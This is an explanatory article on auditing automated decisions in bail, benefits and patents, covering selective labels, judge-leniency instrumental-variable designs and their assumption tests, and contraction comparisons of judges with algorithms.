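# Auditing decisions after one AI model replaces many human deciders

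## Unseen outcomes and the replacement of human deciders

Courts, benefit offices and patent offices have long divided their cases among many human deciders, such as judges, caseworkers and examiners. A decider is any person or model that makes the decision in a case. Human deciders differ, so one judge may release a defendant while another jails someone with a similar record. When chance determines which judge each defendant gets, researchers can compare what happens to the defendants afterward and learn something about the effects of jail. A single AI model that handles every case treats the two defendants alike. That may well be fairer, but it removes this comparison, so anyone auditing the model (checking from outside whether its decisions are sound and how they affect people) needs another source of evidence.

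When a judge's decision keeps someone in jail until trial, no one can observe how that person would have behaved if released. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the arrested person leave without depositing money. Suppose the judge requires cash, and a man who cannot raise it waits in jail for his trial. His file cannot show whether he would have returned to court, or committed a crime in the meantime, had he gone home. Cash bail does not always lead to detention, however. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain from their own experiment in the county that some people pay the bail, and that some people with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority has asked for a hold.

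A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to the same person if the judge had decided the other way. Every case has one, including the cases of people who were released. But bail records are lopsided, because the court learns how released defendants behave and learns nothing comparable about the rest. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict, and labels are selective when the outcome is recorded only for people who received one of the decisions. Bail is the standard example, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) extends the point to decisions that screen people in or out generally. A bank, for example, never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

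*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the notation Y = ZY*. In the bail case, Y* is what the person would do if released (1 for a new crime, 0 for none), Z is 1 for release and 0 for detention, and Y is the outcome recorded in the data. Y is therefore zero for every detained person, whatever the value of Y*. These zeros correctly show that detained people committed no crimes outside jail, but not whether they would have done so if released.

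### Two questions for an audit

An auditor may want to know what a decision does to people, such as whether detention makes them lose their jobs or makes them more likely to plead guilty. This is the effect question. The selection question is whether the decider picks the right people, which here means whether those now in jail would have offended or missed their court dates if released. Even a judge who predicted this perfectly could make detention decisions that ruin people's working lives, so showing that a decider selects well doesn't answer the effect question.

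The distinction follows one that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, drew for economists. A policymaker in a drought who is thinking of paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders about an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. They write the two needs as parts of one derivative:

dπ/dX₀ = (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

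Here X₀ is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The first term is the decision's direct effect on the payoff, which depends on Y, so the policymaker has to predict Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the decision on the outcome, which can be estimated only from causal evidence. The second term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one does not change the weather, while the first is zero for a rain dance, which has no value apart from the rain.

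Kleinberg and colleagues call bail an "umbrella problem" because the judge's decision depends on how likely the defendant is to commit a crime, just as the decision to carry an umbrella depends on the chance of rain. A forecaster can check every rain forecast, since carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. But when a judge detains a defendant, an auditor can't observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

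Kleinberg and colleagues' own example, hip and knee replacement, is easier in this respect because a death is visible with or without surgery. The operation takes months to improve a patient's comfort, so it is futile for someone who dies within the year. Among 98,090 Medicare patients who had a joint replaced in 2010, 4.2 percent died between one and twelve months afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on two thirds of these patients and tested it on the rest. In the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24.2 percent died in that period. This is evidence that doctors had selected many patients whose early death was predictable. It provides little evidence about the effect of surgery, but the conclusion still depends on an assumption about that effect, because the riskiest patients might also have been in the most pain and had the most to gain. As a reasonable but indirect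 check, Kleinberg and colleagues examined visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections, and found no significant variation with predicted risk.

### Why accuracy on recorded cases answers neither

Vendors and agencies often report how accurately a model predicts outcomes in past cases. Suppose a judge released 70 of 100 defendants and detained 30, and a model's forecasts were right for 63 of the 70, or 90 percent. Its forecasts for the other 30 cannot be checked because those defendants were detained. The model's accuracy over the whole group would be 93 percent if all 30 forecasts were right and 63 percent if all were wrong. An auditor also cannot tell from the records how many of the 30 detentions prevented a crime; the number could be anything from none to 30.

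An auditor can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar files. This assumption is sound if the judge saw only the file, or if whatever else influenced the judge was unrelated to conduct. But judges see more than the file. If a judge detained a defendant for making threats in the courtroom, the released people who match him on paper are probably safer than he is, and a model trained on them will underestimate his risk. If the judge was merely tired, they may match him well. An auditor cannot tell from the recorded cases which of these happened, so the 2026 paper on algorithmic frontiers treats a judge's private information as a complication on top of the missing outcomes.

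The missing outcomes also make old records much better for testing a proposal to be stricter than a proposal to be more lenient. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this problem, which D'Amour encountered as a graduate student advising a microlending company. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record for loans the officer had refused and the model would have approved. A loan that goes bad costs the lender money, while a wrong refusal, which leaves no repayment record to reveal it, mainly harms the applicant.

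The Dane County data are also missing some outcomes. The trial there tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score built from age and nine facts about criminal history. A fixed formula turns the score into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. In 943 hearings, the judge decided without seeing the recommendation. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond where the formula favored cash, and the court could observe what followed. In another 89, the judge required cash where the formula favored a signature bond, so the data don't show how those 89 people would have behaved on a signature bond.

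Some outcomes remain unseen after a model replaces the human deciders. In the setting of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model scores each applicant and accepts those at or above a threshold, and the institution learns outcomes only for those accepted. The paper calls it naive to evaluate the next model only on accepted cases, because the previous model's threshold selected them.

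Estimating the effect of jail on earnings poses a different problem. Employment records may well cover everyone, jailed or not, but the people a judge detains differ from those the judge releases, often in ways that affect their job prospects. A simple comparison of the two groups' earnings therefore mixes the effect of jail with these existing differences. Even a perfect forecast of crime would not solve this problem.

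### Comparisons that nobody planned

The way courts assign cases has helped with both questions. Busy courts divide cases among several judges, often by rota or at random, and some judges detain defendants more readily than others. Similar groups of people therefore get different treatment for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Researchers call this a natural experiment because it resembles an experiment but nobody designed it as one. The assigned judge serves as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision a person gets. If defendants before the stricter judge later work less, and the judges differ in nothing else that matters, detention is the likely cause. Dividing the gap in employment by the gap in detention rates then gives an estimate of its effect. Case assignment also helps with selection, because the lenient judge releases some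 people whom the strict one would have held, and their conduct goes on record.

The condition "in no other way" is hard to meet. A judge who detains more defendants may also set harsher conditions of release, or sentence more heavily if the same judge keeps the case. Cases must also actually be assigned by chance, so having many deciders is not enough if the hard cases always go to the most experienced of them.

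Variation between judges is hard to justify to defendants, whose liberty should not depend on which judge is on duty, and agencies regard such variation as a fault. When the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began to automate some decisions on death benefits in 2020, it wanted them to be faster, more accurate and more consistent, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). Consistency is a proper aim for a benefits office, but complete consistency would remove the differences that researchers learn from.

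### How far replacement had gone by late 2026

"AI in government decisions" covers three arrangements, and the differences between them matter to an auditor. In assistance, software gathers or summarizes evidence and a person decides. In recommendation, software proposes a decision and a person accepts or rejects it. In full automation, no person takes part in the case. In 2026, the US federal government had examples of assistance and full automation, and one agency had put an example of recommendation on hold.

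Most of the automation assists human deciders. VA's disability program paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal 2025, according to VA figures cited in testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A 2022 law, the PACT Act, called on VA to embrace automated decision support. The resulting tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's file and federal records and compiles a summary sheet for the claims processor who sets the disability rating. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reported in 2026 that the tool covered more than 170 diagnostic codes. A former VA official told the newsroom that gathering and digesting evidence had taken up about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending, which explains why the agency started there. Government Executive (2026) reported that VA proposed $47.8 million for "Decision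 Intelligence and Automation" in fiscal 2027, $4.7 million more than the year before.

The patent office is also moving toward AI. In October 2026, its acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten review to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). Examiners would still make the decisions under that plan. Medicare is piloting AI in prior authorization, the advance approval that some treatments need.

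VA also listed Smart Ratings Recommendation in its December 2025 inventory of AI programs. The system would have proposed a disability rating for a processor to review and approve, but a spokesman told The War Horse that VA had paused it indefinitely.

Software fully automates the granting of some claims from survivors of veterans who died of service-connected causes. It reads the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules, writes the decision, authorizes the payment and sends the letter. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that automation granted 8,100 such claims between September 2023 and August 2024. This software differs from a model that decides every claim because it uses rules written by staff, not a model trained on past decisions, and it can only grant claims. A claim that fails any rule goes to an employee, so employees still make every refusal.

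The inspector general's team drew two samples of 80 automated grants and checked them by rereading the files. This was possible because entitlement depends on law and on evidence already in the file, whereas judging a bail decision depends on conduct that never took place. The evidence supported most of the grants. But at least 8,000 of the decisions or their letters had a legal or procedural fault, often an incomplete list of evidence, and at least 2 percent of the decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. VA's quality checklist was less thorough for automated claims than for claims decided by staff. Because the rules are fixed, a faulty rule keeps producing the same error until someone repairs it. The PACT Act also called for VA to plan on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end", but the plan VA gave Congress did not disclose that some of these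 grants were automated from start to finish.

Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. This does not contradict the inspector general, because survivors' death benefits are a separate program. At the same hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski, a Democrat, said that VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that the AI tools often produced incorrect information.

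Other accounts describe strain on reviewers. VA raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month in 2025, and a former rater told The War Horse that the summary tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had overlooked. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports similar complaints from VA employees. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) links inaccurate decisions and denials to the push for speed.

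VA's accuracy figures do not settle the dispute. In spring 2026, VA's own checks found that raters decided about 94 percent of individual medical issues correctly, compared with a target of 98 percent and a rate near 97 percent in early 2022. A VA spokesman replied that the rate had been as low as 90 percent at the end of the previous administration and had since risen. Over the same years, VA hired more than 10,000 processors, introduced the software and pressed for faster decisions, and the effects of these changes cannot be separated using a single national series.

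*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and resource cuts. Rojas was talking about AI tools and agents that run on agency networks with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, not about who gets a benefit. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favor of keeping people in the loop at the same event. Rojas's remark is weak evidence about benefit decisions, but VA's critics also describe a shortage of staff.

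For an auditor, how often a person departs from the software's proposals matters more than the person's signature on a decision. In Dane County, the judge's decision went against the risk tool's recommendation in about 30 percent of hearings when the judge did not see the recommendation, and in about 25 percent when the judge did. Seeing it therefore moved the judge somewhat toward the formula but left a good deal of independent judgment in place, at least in one county and with a simple score. A rater with a quota and a finished summary on the screen may behave quite differently, and an agency can find out only if it records both what the software proposed and what the person decided.

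## Measuring a decision's effect from differences between deciders

In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey documented how differently the state's trial judges sentenced people. Defendants were assigned to judges by chance, and the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7 percent of those convicted, while the most lenient imprisoned 33.6 percent. A leniency design, also called a judge or examiner design, uses chance assignment to stricter or more lenient deciders to measure a decision's effect, such as how prison affects people. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes Jeffrey Kling's 2006 study of prison terms and later earnings as pioneering, and its online appendix lists 136 economic studies that use the method. The deciders in these studies include bankruptcy judges, disability examiners, child protection workers and ambulance companies, which affect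 where a patient receives care.

### Two judges and a lottery

Suppose a court divides 2,000 defendants by lottery between two judges, 1,000 each. One judge releases 80 percent of them before trial and the other 60 percent. A year later, 46 percent of the lenient judge's defendants have jobs, compared with 42 percent of the strict judge's. Apart from chance, and if the judges affect employment only by releasing or detaining people, the 4-point gap in employment comes from the 20-point gap in release:

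effect of release = (46 − 42) / (80 − 60) = 4/20 = 0.20

The lenient judge released 200 more defendants, and 40 more of that judge's defendants had jobs. Release therefore raised employment by 20 percentage points among the people whose release depended on which judge they were assigned.

These people are the marginal cases, the 20 percent of defendants whom the lenient judge would release and the strict judge would detain. Both judges would release another 60 percent and detain the remaining 20 percent. Which judge they draw makes no difference to these two groups, so they add nothing to the gap. Dividing the defendants this way requires monotonicity, the assumption that a more lenient decider grants everything a stricter one would grant.

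Researchers can also use the court's records to work out how marginal defendants fared under each decision. Suppose 430 of the lenient judge's released defendants had jobs, as did 30 of those who had been detained. For the strict judge, the figures were 350 and 70. The lenient judge released 200 more defendants and had 80 more who were released and working, so 40 percent of marginal defendants work if released. The strict judge detained 200 more defendants and had 40 more who had been detained and were working, so 20 percent work if detained. The difference is again 20 points. Comparing everyone released with everyone detained, regardless of judge, would give employment rates of 56 and 17 percent. That 39-point gap is nearly twice the true effect, because the judges tended to release people who had better prospects anyway.

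The method needs many cases. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the sampling error by five, so even with 2,000 defendants the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to about 40 points. A deliberate lottery confined to close cases can give a more precise estimate.

### The procedure with many deciders

Most courts and agencies have more than two deciders, and chance usually operates only within an office, a shift or a year. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, give a checklist for such settings. With the calculation of leniency as a separate step, it runs roughly as follows:

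1. Find out how cases reach deciders, and within which groups of cases the assignment is effectively random.
2. Compute each decider's leniency relative to the others who could have received the same case.
3. Check balance, meaning that lenient and strict deciders received similar cases. Facts that predate the assignment, such as a criminal record, should not depend on which decider a person drew.
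4. Estimate the effect.
5. Test the assumptions as far as the data allow.
6. Describe the marginal cases, since the estimate applies to them.

With many deciders, the general formula is

effect = Σ yᵢℓᵢ / Σ xᵢℓᵢ

where yᵢ is the outcome in case i, xᵢ is 1 if the decider granted the request and 0 otherwise, and ℓᵢ is the decider's relative leniency. In the simplest setting, ℓᵢ is the decider's grant rate minus the average rate in the office. The two judges above have relative leniencies of +0.1 and −0.1. The top of the fraction is then 0.1 × 460 − 0.1 × 420 = 4, and the bottom is 0.1 × 800 − 0.1 × 600 = 20, which gives the same answer as before.

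When assignment depends on several things, such as the office and the year, the researcher uses them as control variables. The researcher creates an indicator for each decider (1 if that decider had the case, 0 if not), regresses each indicator on the controls, and keeps the residuals, which are the parts the controls do not predict. The relative leniency for case i is ℓᵢ = z̃ᵢ′π, where z̃ᵢ contains the residuals for that case and π contains the differences in leniency between deciders.

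No one knows a decider's true leniency, so researchers estimate it from the decider's own decisions. Suppose a patent examiner has granted two of four applications and then takes a fifth. The grant rate becomes 60 percent if the examiner grants it and 40 percent if not, so the fifth applicant's own result changes the examiner's measured leniency by 20 points. Strong applicants win more often, so they will seem to have been assigned lenient examiners even when assignment was random. This biases the estimated effect of a grant toward the simple comparison of winners and losers that the design was meant to replace. With 200 cases per examiner, a single case moves the rate by only half a point, but many offices have hundreds of examiners with few cases each.

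Two-stage least squares, the standard estimator for instruments, keeps some of the bias of the simple comparison. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give the rule of thumb that its bias is roughly the simple comparison's bias divided by (1 − R²) × E[F]. R² is the share of variation in decisions that the deciders' identities explain, and it is usually close to zero. E[F] is the expected value of the F statistic, which measures how strongly those identities predict decisions. If E[F] is 5 and R² is close to zero, about a fifth of the original bias remains.

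The remedy is to leave a case out when computing the leniency of its own decider. With controls, this needs some care. If a researcher leaves the case out of the examiner's rate but then subtracts an office average that still includes it, a grant lowers the examiner's relative leniency and usually biases the estimate the other way. The unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which Kolesár proposed in 2013, avoids both errors. For each case, it estimates the differences between deciders from all the other cases and combines them with that case's residuals:

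ℓ₋ᵢ = z̃ᵢ′π₋ᵢ

A case's own decision therefore has a weight of zero in its leniency measure. A matrix formula computes the measure for all cases in one step, without a separate regression for each. If a whole shift of cases goes to one judge, researchers should leave the whole shift out of the measure, because people arrested on the same day may resemble one another. They should also cluster standard errors by shift. The way cases are assigned does not justify clustering by judge, though this is common.

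### What a first patent does for a startup

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues applied the procedure to data from a 2020 study by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist on whether winning a first patent leads a startup to innovate more. Examiners approved 65 percent of the 32,514 first-time applications in the data.

The US patent office sends each application to an art unit, a group of examiners who specialize in a technology. Many units assign examiners by the last digit of the application's serial number, and others give the next application to the first examiner who is free. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore compared examiners only within the same art unit and year. The cases looked balanced on seven of eight characteristics at the 5 percent level, and on all eight at the 1 percent level. Lenient examiners did not, for instance, receive startups with noticeably more venture capital.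 But the most direct measures of an application's quality, the decisions of the European and Japanese patent offices, were available for few startups. Those two checks had standard errors of 21 and 126 percentage points, so they could have missed a large imbalance.

The table gives the estimated effect of a first patent in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Later outcome | Simple comparison | Two-stage least squares | UJIVE |
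|---|---|---|---|
| Files another application | 23.4 (0.6) | 23.2 (1.6) | 17.3 (5.5) |
| Wins another patent | 22.3 (0.5) | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.9 (5.0) |
| Has a later patent that someone cites | 16.4 (0.5) | 17.3 (1.4) | 18.3 (4.9) |

A first patent clearly helps on all three measures. The two-stage estimates lie between the simple comparison and UJIVE, as the theory predicts, and their small standard errors make them look more precise than they are. The evidence is weaker on how much to correct the simple comparison. The UJIVE estimate of the effect on further applications is 6 points below the simple comparison, but its standard error is 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference.

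### How the assumptions fail

A leniency design depends on chance assignment, on the decider affecting the outcome only through the decision under study, and on monotonicity.

Assignment is not random when some judges specialize in certain crimes or sit at particular times of day. Researchers can control for this only if the records show the specialty or the schedule.

A bail judge may affect a defendant's outcome through a second channel if the judge also decides whether the defendant gets a public defender. If the judges who release more people also appoint more defenders, a researcher will attribute some of the defenders' effect to release. Similarly, a strict patent examiner may also be slow, and a long wait leaves a startup uncertain about its rights. These other channels don't bias the estimate if they are unrelated to leniency, but a researcher can check this only if someone recorded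 details such as defender appointments and waiting times.

Monotonicity is the hardest assumption to defend. Chyn and colleagues describe a judge who detains a defendant when the chance of misconduct, as the judge sees it, reaches a threshold:

τ = b / (a + b + c)

Here a is the loss the judge assigns to releasing someone who then misbehaves, b the loss from detaining someone who would have behaved, and c the benefit of detaining someone who would not have. Monotonicity holds if all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in τ. But people who weigh several criteria rarely agree on a ranking. Patent examiners, for example, must consider whether an invention is useful, novel and non-obvious.

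Prejudice also changes the ranking. In an example from their appendix, Chyn and colleagues imagine a judge who detains everyone with a criminal record, which is half of all defendants. Another judge detains only a tenth of defendants, but that tenth is every member of a minority group, with or without a record. The first judge is stricter overall but would release a minority defendant with no record, whom the second judge would detain.

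People like this defendant can make an estimate badly wrong, because the formula gives them a negative weight. Suppose the lenient judge in the two-judge example would release 250 people whom the strict judge would detain, and the strict judge would release 50 whom the lenient judge would detain. The release rates still differ by 20 points. If release raises employment by 10 points among the 250 and by 60 points among the 50, the lenient judge's defendants gain 25 jobs from the first group and lose 30 from the second. The formula gives an effect of −2.5 points, even though release raises employment in both groups.

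Differences in skill can have the same result. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. The data cover more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows. If monotonicity held, a radiologist who diagnosed more patients would catch every case caught by a colleague who diagnosed fewer, and should leave fewer sick people undiagnosed. Chan reports in *Selection with Skills* that radiologists who diagnosed more patients instead had higher false omission rates, meaning that a larger share of the patients they cleared had pneumonia.

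Radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often also miss more cases, which Chan and colleagues attribute to differences in skill. Radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones compensate by diagnosing more people, but they still miss more of the sick. In the estimated model, skill explains 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions. A researcher who used the assigned radiologist as an instrument might wrongly conclude that diagnosing patients causes pneumonia to go undetected. Researchers could detect this problem because missed pneumonia can show up later. Similar differences in skill among bail judges are harder to notice because of selective labels.

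### Testing the assumptions

The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false but can never prove it true. One test (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) compares deciders with similar leniency. If monotonicity holds and judges affect outcomes only through the release decision, two judges with the same release rate release the same kinds of people, so their defendants' average outcomes should match apart from chance. If their release rates differ, average outcomes may differ too, but only by as much as the extra releases could explain.

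Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest also checking whether the implied result for the marginal cases is possible. In the two-judge example, 40 percent of marginal defendants worked if released, which is possible. If only 340 of the lenient judge's released defendants had worked, instead of 430, the total would have been below the strict judge's 350 and the implied share would have been an impossible −5 percent. This check tests a weaker condition called average monotonicity. For each person, the deciders who would grant the request must be at least as lenient on average as those who would refuse it, although a stricter decider may sometimes grant a request that a more lenient one would refuse. The check will probably detect only gross violations.

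Chyn and colleagues used several tests in a study of bail in Miami-Dade County, Florida, between 2006 and 2014. They limited the sample to weekend hearings, where judges served in rotation, and to judges with at least 200 cases, which left 91,282 cases and 146 judges. The treatment was release within three days of the hearing. Defendants' recorded characteristics did not predict the leniency of their judge (p = 0.21), which is consistent with chance assignment. But the test comparing similarly lenient judges rejected, at the 1 percent level, the joint assumption that the judges satisfied monotonicity and affected outcomes only through release.

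They then resorted to the weaker average conditions. A more lenient judge made release more likely in every subgroup they examined, as average monotonicity requires, although for violent offenses the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. They could not check other channels, such as appointing public defenders, because they had no data on them.

Under these weaker assumptions, the preferred estimate is that release reduced the chance of conviction by 43 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 83). The simple comparison gave a reduction of 23 points, two-stage least squares 27 and UJIVE 29. UJIVE left out only the defendant's own case, while the preferred estimate left out the whole court shift. The result supports the view that release lowers convictions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

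The marginal defendants mostly faced minor charges. Only 28 percent had a felony charge, compared with 52 percent of all defendants, and 5 percent had a violent one, compared with 21 percent. About 96 percent of the marginal defendants would have been convicted if detained. Chyn and colleagues suggest that many people accused of small crimes plead guilty to get out of jail. Misdemeanor cases took about 49 days to resolve when the defendant was in jail and 152 days when the defendant was free, which fits this explanation.

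Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, developed a more demanding test. Suppose the treatment is detention and the outcome is conviction. If the assumptions hold, then as judges become stricter, the share of all their defendants who are both detained and convicted cannot fall, and the share who are both released and convicted cannot rise. The same must be true of acquittals or, for an outcome such as earnings, of every range of values. Coulibaly and colleagues proved that the test is sharp, meaning that it uses all the evidence in the data against the assumptions. A court's data can still pass when the assumptions are violated, especially if there are few cases. In simulations with 20 judges and substantial violations, the test detected over 90 percent of the violations with 2,000 cases, but as few as 17 percent with 500.

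Coulibaly and colleagues tested the design's assumptions on records from Philadelphia, where eight magistrates set bail in 331,971 cases. Megan Stevenson had earlier used differences between the magistrates to estimate that detention made conviction 13 percent more likely. The test rejected the assumptions for robbery (p = 0.033), drug sales (p = 0.005) and drug possession (p below 0.001), but not for aggravated assault or for all cases together (p = 0.82).

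The result for all cases gives little reassurance. If the assumptions hold for every defendant, they must hold for those charged with robbery or drug offenses, so pooling the cases probably hid the problem. The three rejections are not equally strong. After a standard correction for running five tests at once, the result for drug offenses would still be significant, but the result for robbery would not. Coulibaly and colleagues also had to assume that the year, month and weekday of a case shift its outcome by fixed amounts. If that is wrong, it may explain part of the rejection.

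Judicial panels provide more direct evidence, because several judges decide the same case and researchers can see who disagreed. Henrik Sigstad studied panels in four settings. According to Chyn and colleagues, he found that pairs of judges often violated monotonicity, but that violations of the average condition were much rarer and gave little negative weight to the people affected. This is encouraging for leniency designs in general, but it may not apply to bail judges, who sit alone and may disagree more than judges who discuss a case.

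### Repairs when a test fails

Researchers can often assume average monotonicity instead of full monotonicity and still get a meaningful average effect for marginal cases. But whether the weaker condition holds can depend on which deciders are in the sample. In Chyn and colleagues' appendix example of biased judges, four judges satisfy average monotonicity. When the judge who detains the most people is removed, the other three violate it, even though none of them has changed.

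Clément de Chaisemartin proposed a different solution in 2017. Some people would get the decision only from the stricter decider, but the estimate is still valid if the decision has the same average effect on enough of the people on whom the deciders differ in the usual direction. The two groups then cancel out, and the estimate describes the remaining marginal cases. Researchers can rarely identify those cases, and may struggle to argue that the effects match.

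Coulibaly and colleagues suggest comparing judges only with others who share recorded characteristics, such as race, political party or experience. Judges then need to rank defendants alike only within each group. This also permits some other channels, provided they depend only on the characteristics that define the group. However, grouping leaves fewer comparisons. If eight judges are split evenly into four groups, each can be compared with only one colleague, and the two must differ in leniency. Their Philadelphia results also suggest accounting for the type of crime, since a magistrate may be lenient about assault but strict about drugs.

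If deciders also affect the outcome through a second channel, and that channel has been recorded, researchers can estimate both effects together, as Farre-Mensa and colleagues did with the speed of patent review. The method works well if each effect is the same for everyone. If effects vary, it requires strict conditions on how deciders choose among the options, and few agencies are likely to meet them.

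### Cases on which all deciders agree

None of these repairs gives direct evidence about cases on which all deciders agree. In the two-judge example, the 4-point gap in employment would be the same whether release helped, harmed or did nothing for the 80 percent of defendants whom both judges would have treated the same way. This group can be large in real courts too. If New Jersey's judges in 1932 had ranked defendants in the same order, about a third of convicted people would have gone to prison under any of them, and about 42 percent under none. The estimate would cover only the remaining quarter, for whom prison depended on the judge.

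With several deciders and full monotonicity, researchers can at least see whether the effect changes within the range of disagreement. They rank the deciders by leniency and compare each with the next, starting with the strictest. If the effect stays about the same throughout, it may well be similar just outside the range. But estimating the average effect for all defendants would require deciders whose release rates ranged from zero to 100 percent.

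Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take the broader view that their patent estimates probably approximate the effect for all first-time applicants, because the marginal applicants resembled the full sample, with no statistically significant differences. One difference is still suggestive. The European office had approved about 20 percent of the marginal applications it had decided, compared with 37 percent in the full sample. Two startups can also look alike in the data even though one has an invention so good that no examiner would refuse it.

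This limits what a court can learn about a large reform from a leniency design. An estimate from marginal defendants is useful to a court that plans to release a few more of the defendants its judges already disagree about. A court that plans to end pretrial detention would also release people whom every judge now detains, and it could predict how they would fare only by extrapolating from marginal defendants.

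## Checking people and algorithms against each other before the change

While many judges still make the decisions, an auditor can test a proposed model on defendants about whom the judges disagree. Lenient judges release some of these defendants, and the auditor can compare the model's forecasts with how they behaved after release. The court has to run this test, or at least save the records for it, before the model replaces the judges.

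### Misconduct in the two-judge example

The two judges in the earlier example each heard 1,000 defendants. One released 80 percent and the other 60 percent. Suppose the court also records misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime before trial. Among the people released, the rate is 18 percent for the lenient judge (144 of 800) and 15 percent for the strict one (90 of 600). If monotonicity holds, the lenient judge's 200 extra releases account for the difference:

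risk of marginal defendants = (144 − 90) / (800 − 600) = 54/200 = 27 percent

The auditor cannot identify these 200 people individually, but can do the same subtraction with a model's forecasts. Suppose the forecasts add up to 130 cases of misconduct among the lenient judge's releases and 100 among the strict judge's. The forecasts then imply 30 cases among the marginal defendants, but there were 54. A court that used this model to decide whom else to release would badly underestimate the risk, even though the model's total for both judges, 230 cases, was close to the actual 234.

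Neither judge released everyone, so the average risk of all defendants is harder to find. One method is to plot each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and draw a straight line through the points. Misconduct rises by 3 percentage points as the release rate goes from 60 to 80 percent, so the line reaches 21 percent when everyone is released. That would mean 210 cases per 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge's 800 releases account for 144 of them, which leaves 66 among the 200 people that judge detained, or 33 percent.

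The line assumes that risk keeps rising at the same pace among people whom neither judge releases. If both judges are good at recognizing the most dangerous defendants, 60 percent of the last 200 might commit misconduct, and the average would be 26.4 percent. The line also assumes that the judges are equally good at ranking defendants. If the strict judge is worse at it, that judge might have had 20 percent misconduct at the lenient judge's release rate instead of 18. A line for the strict judge alone would then reach 25 percent, even though both judges drew from the same pool, which has only one true average. The 21 percent estimate is also subject to chance, and with 1,000 cases per judge, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 27 percent.

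Using more judges reduces the error from chance. It also evens out differences in skill, provided that lenient judges are not systematically better or worse than strict ones at ranking defendants. A few judges who release nearly everyone help most, because the line then has to be extended only slightly to reach the point where everyone is released.

### Letting an algorithm tighten a lenient judge's decisions

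An auditor who asks only what would happen if a model jailed more people can use recorded outcomes, without extending a line. The auditor takes the lenient judge's 800 releases, ranks them by the model's forecast, and counts the 200 riskiest as detained. This leaves 600 people, as many as the strict judge released, and court records show how all of them behaved. If the model's 200 include 80 of the 144 people who committed misconduct, 64 misconduct cases remain, compared with 90 among the strict judge's releases. Choosing the 200 at random would leave about 108. Researchers call this method contraction, because the group of released people only shrinks.

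*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied contraction to bail in New York City. The 2017 working paper describes the design in detail. The data cover 758,027 defendants who were arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 and had a release decision. The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. It predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The city's data showed which cases the same judge had heard. Kleinberg and colleagues grouped cases by courthouse, month and weekday, kept the 577 groups with at least five judges, and compared judges within each group.

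The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants. The next fifth detained 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9 percent fewer missed court dates. Starting from the most lenient judges' releases, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by detaining only 2.8 points more. If it had detained 6.6 points more, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1 percent. The second group of judges could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. On average across the four stricter groups of judges, the algorithm needed 48 percent as many extra detentions as the judges did to achieve the same reduction.

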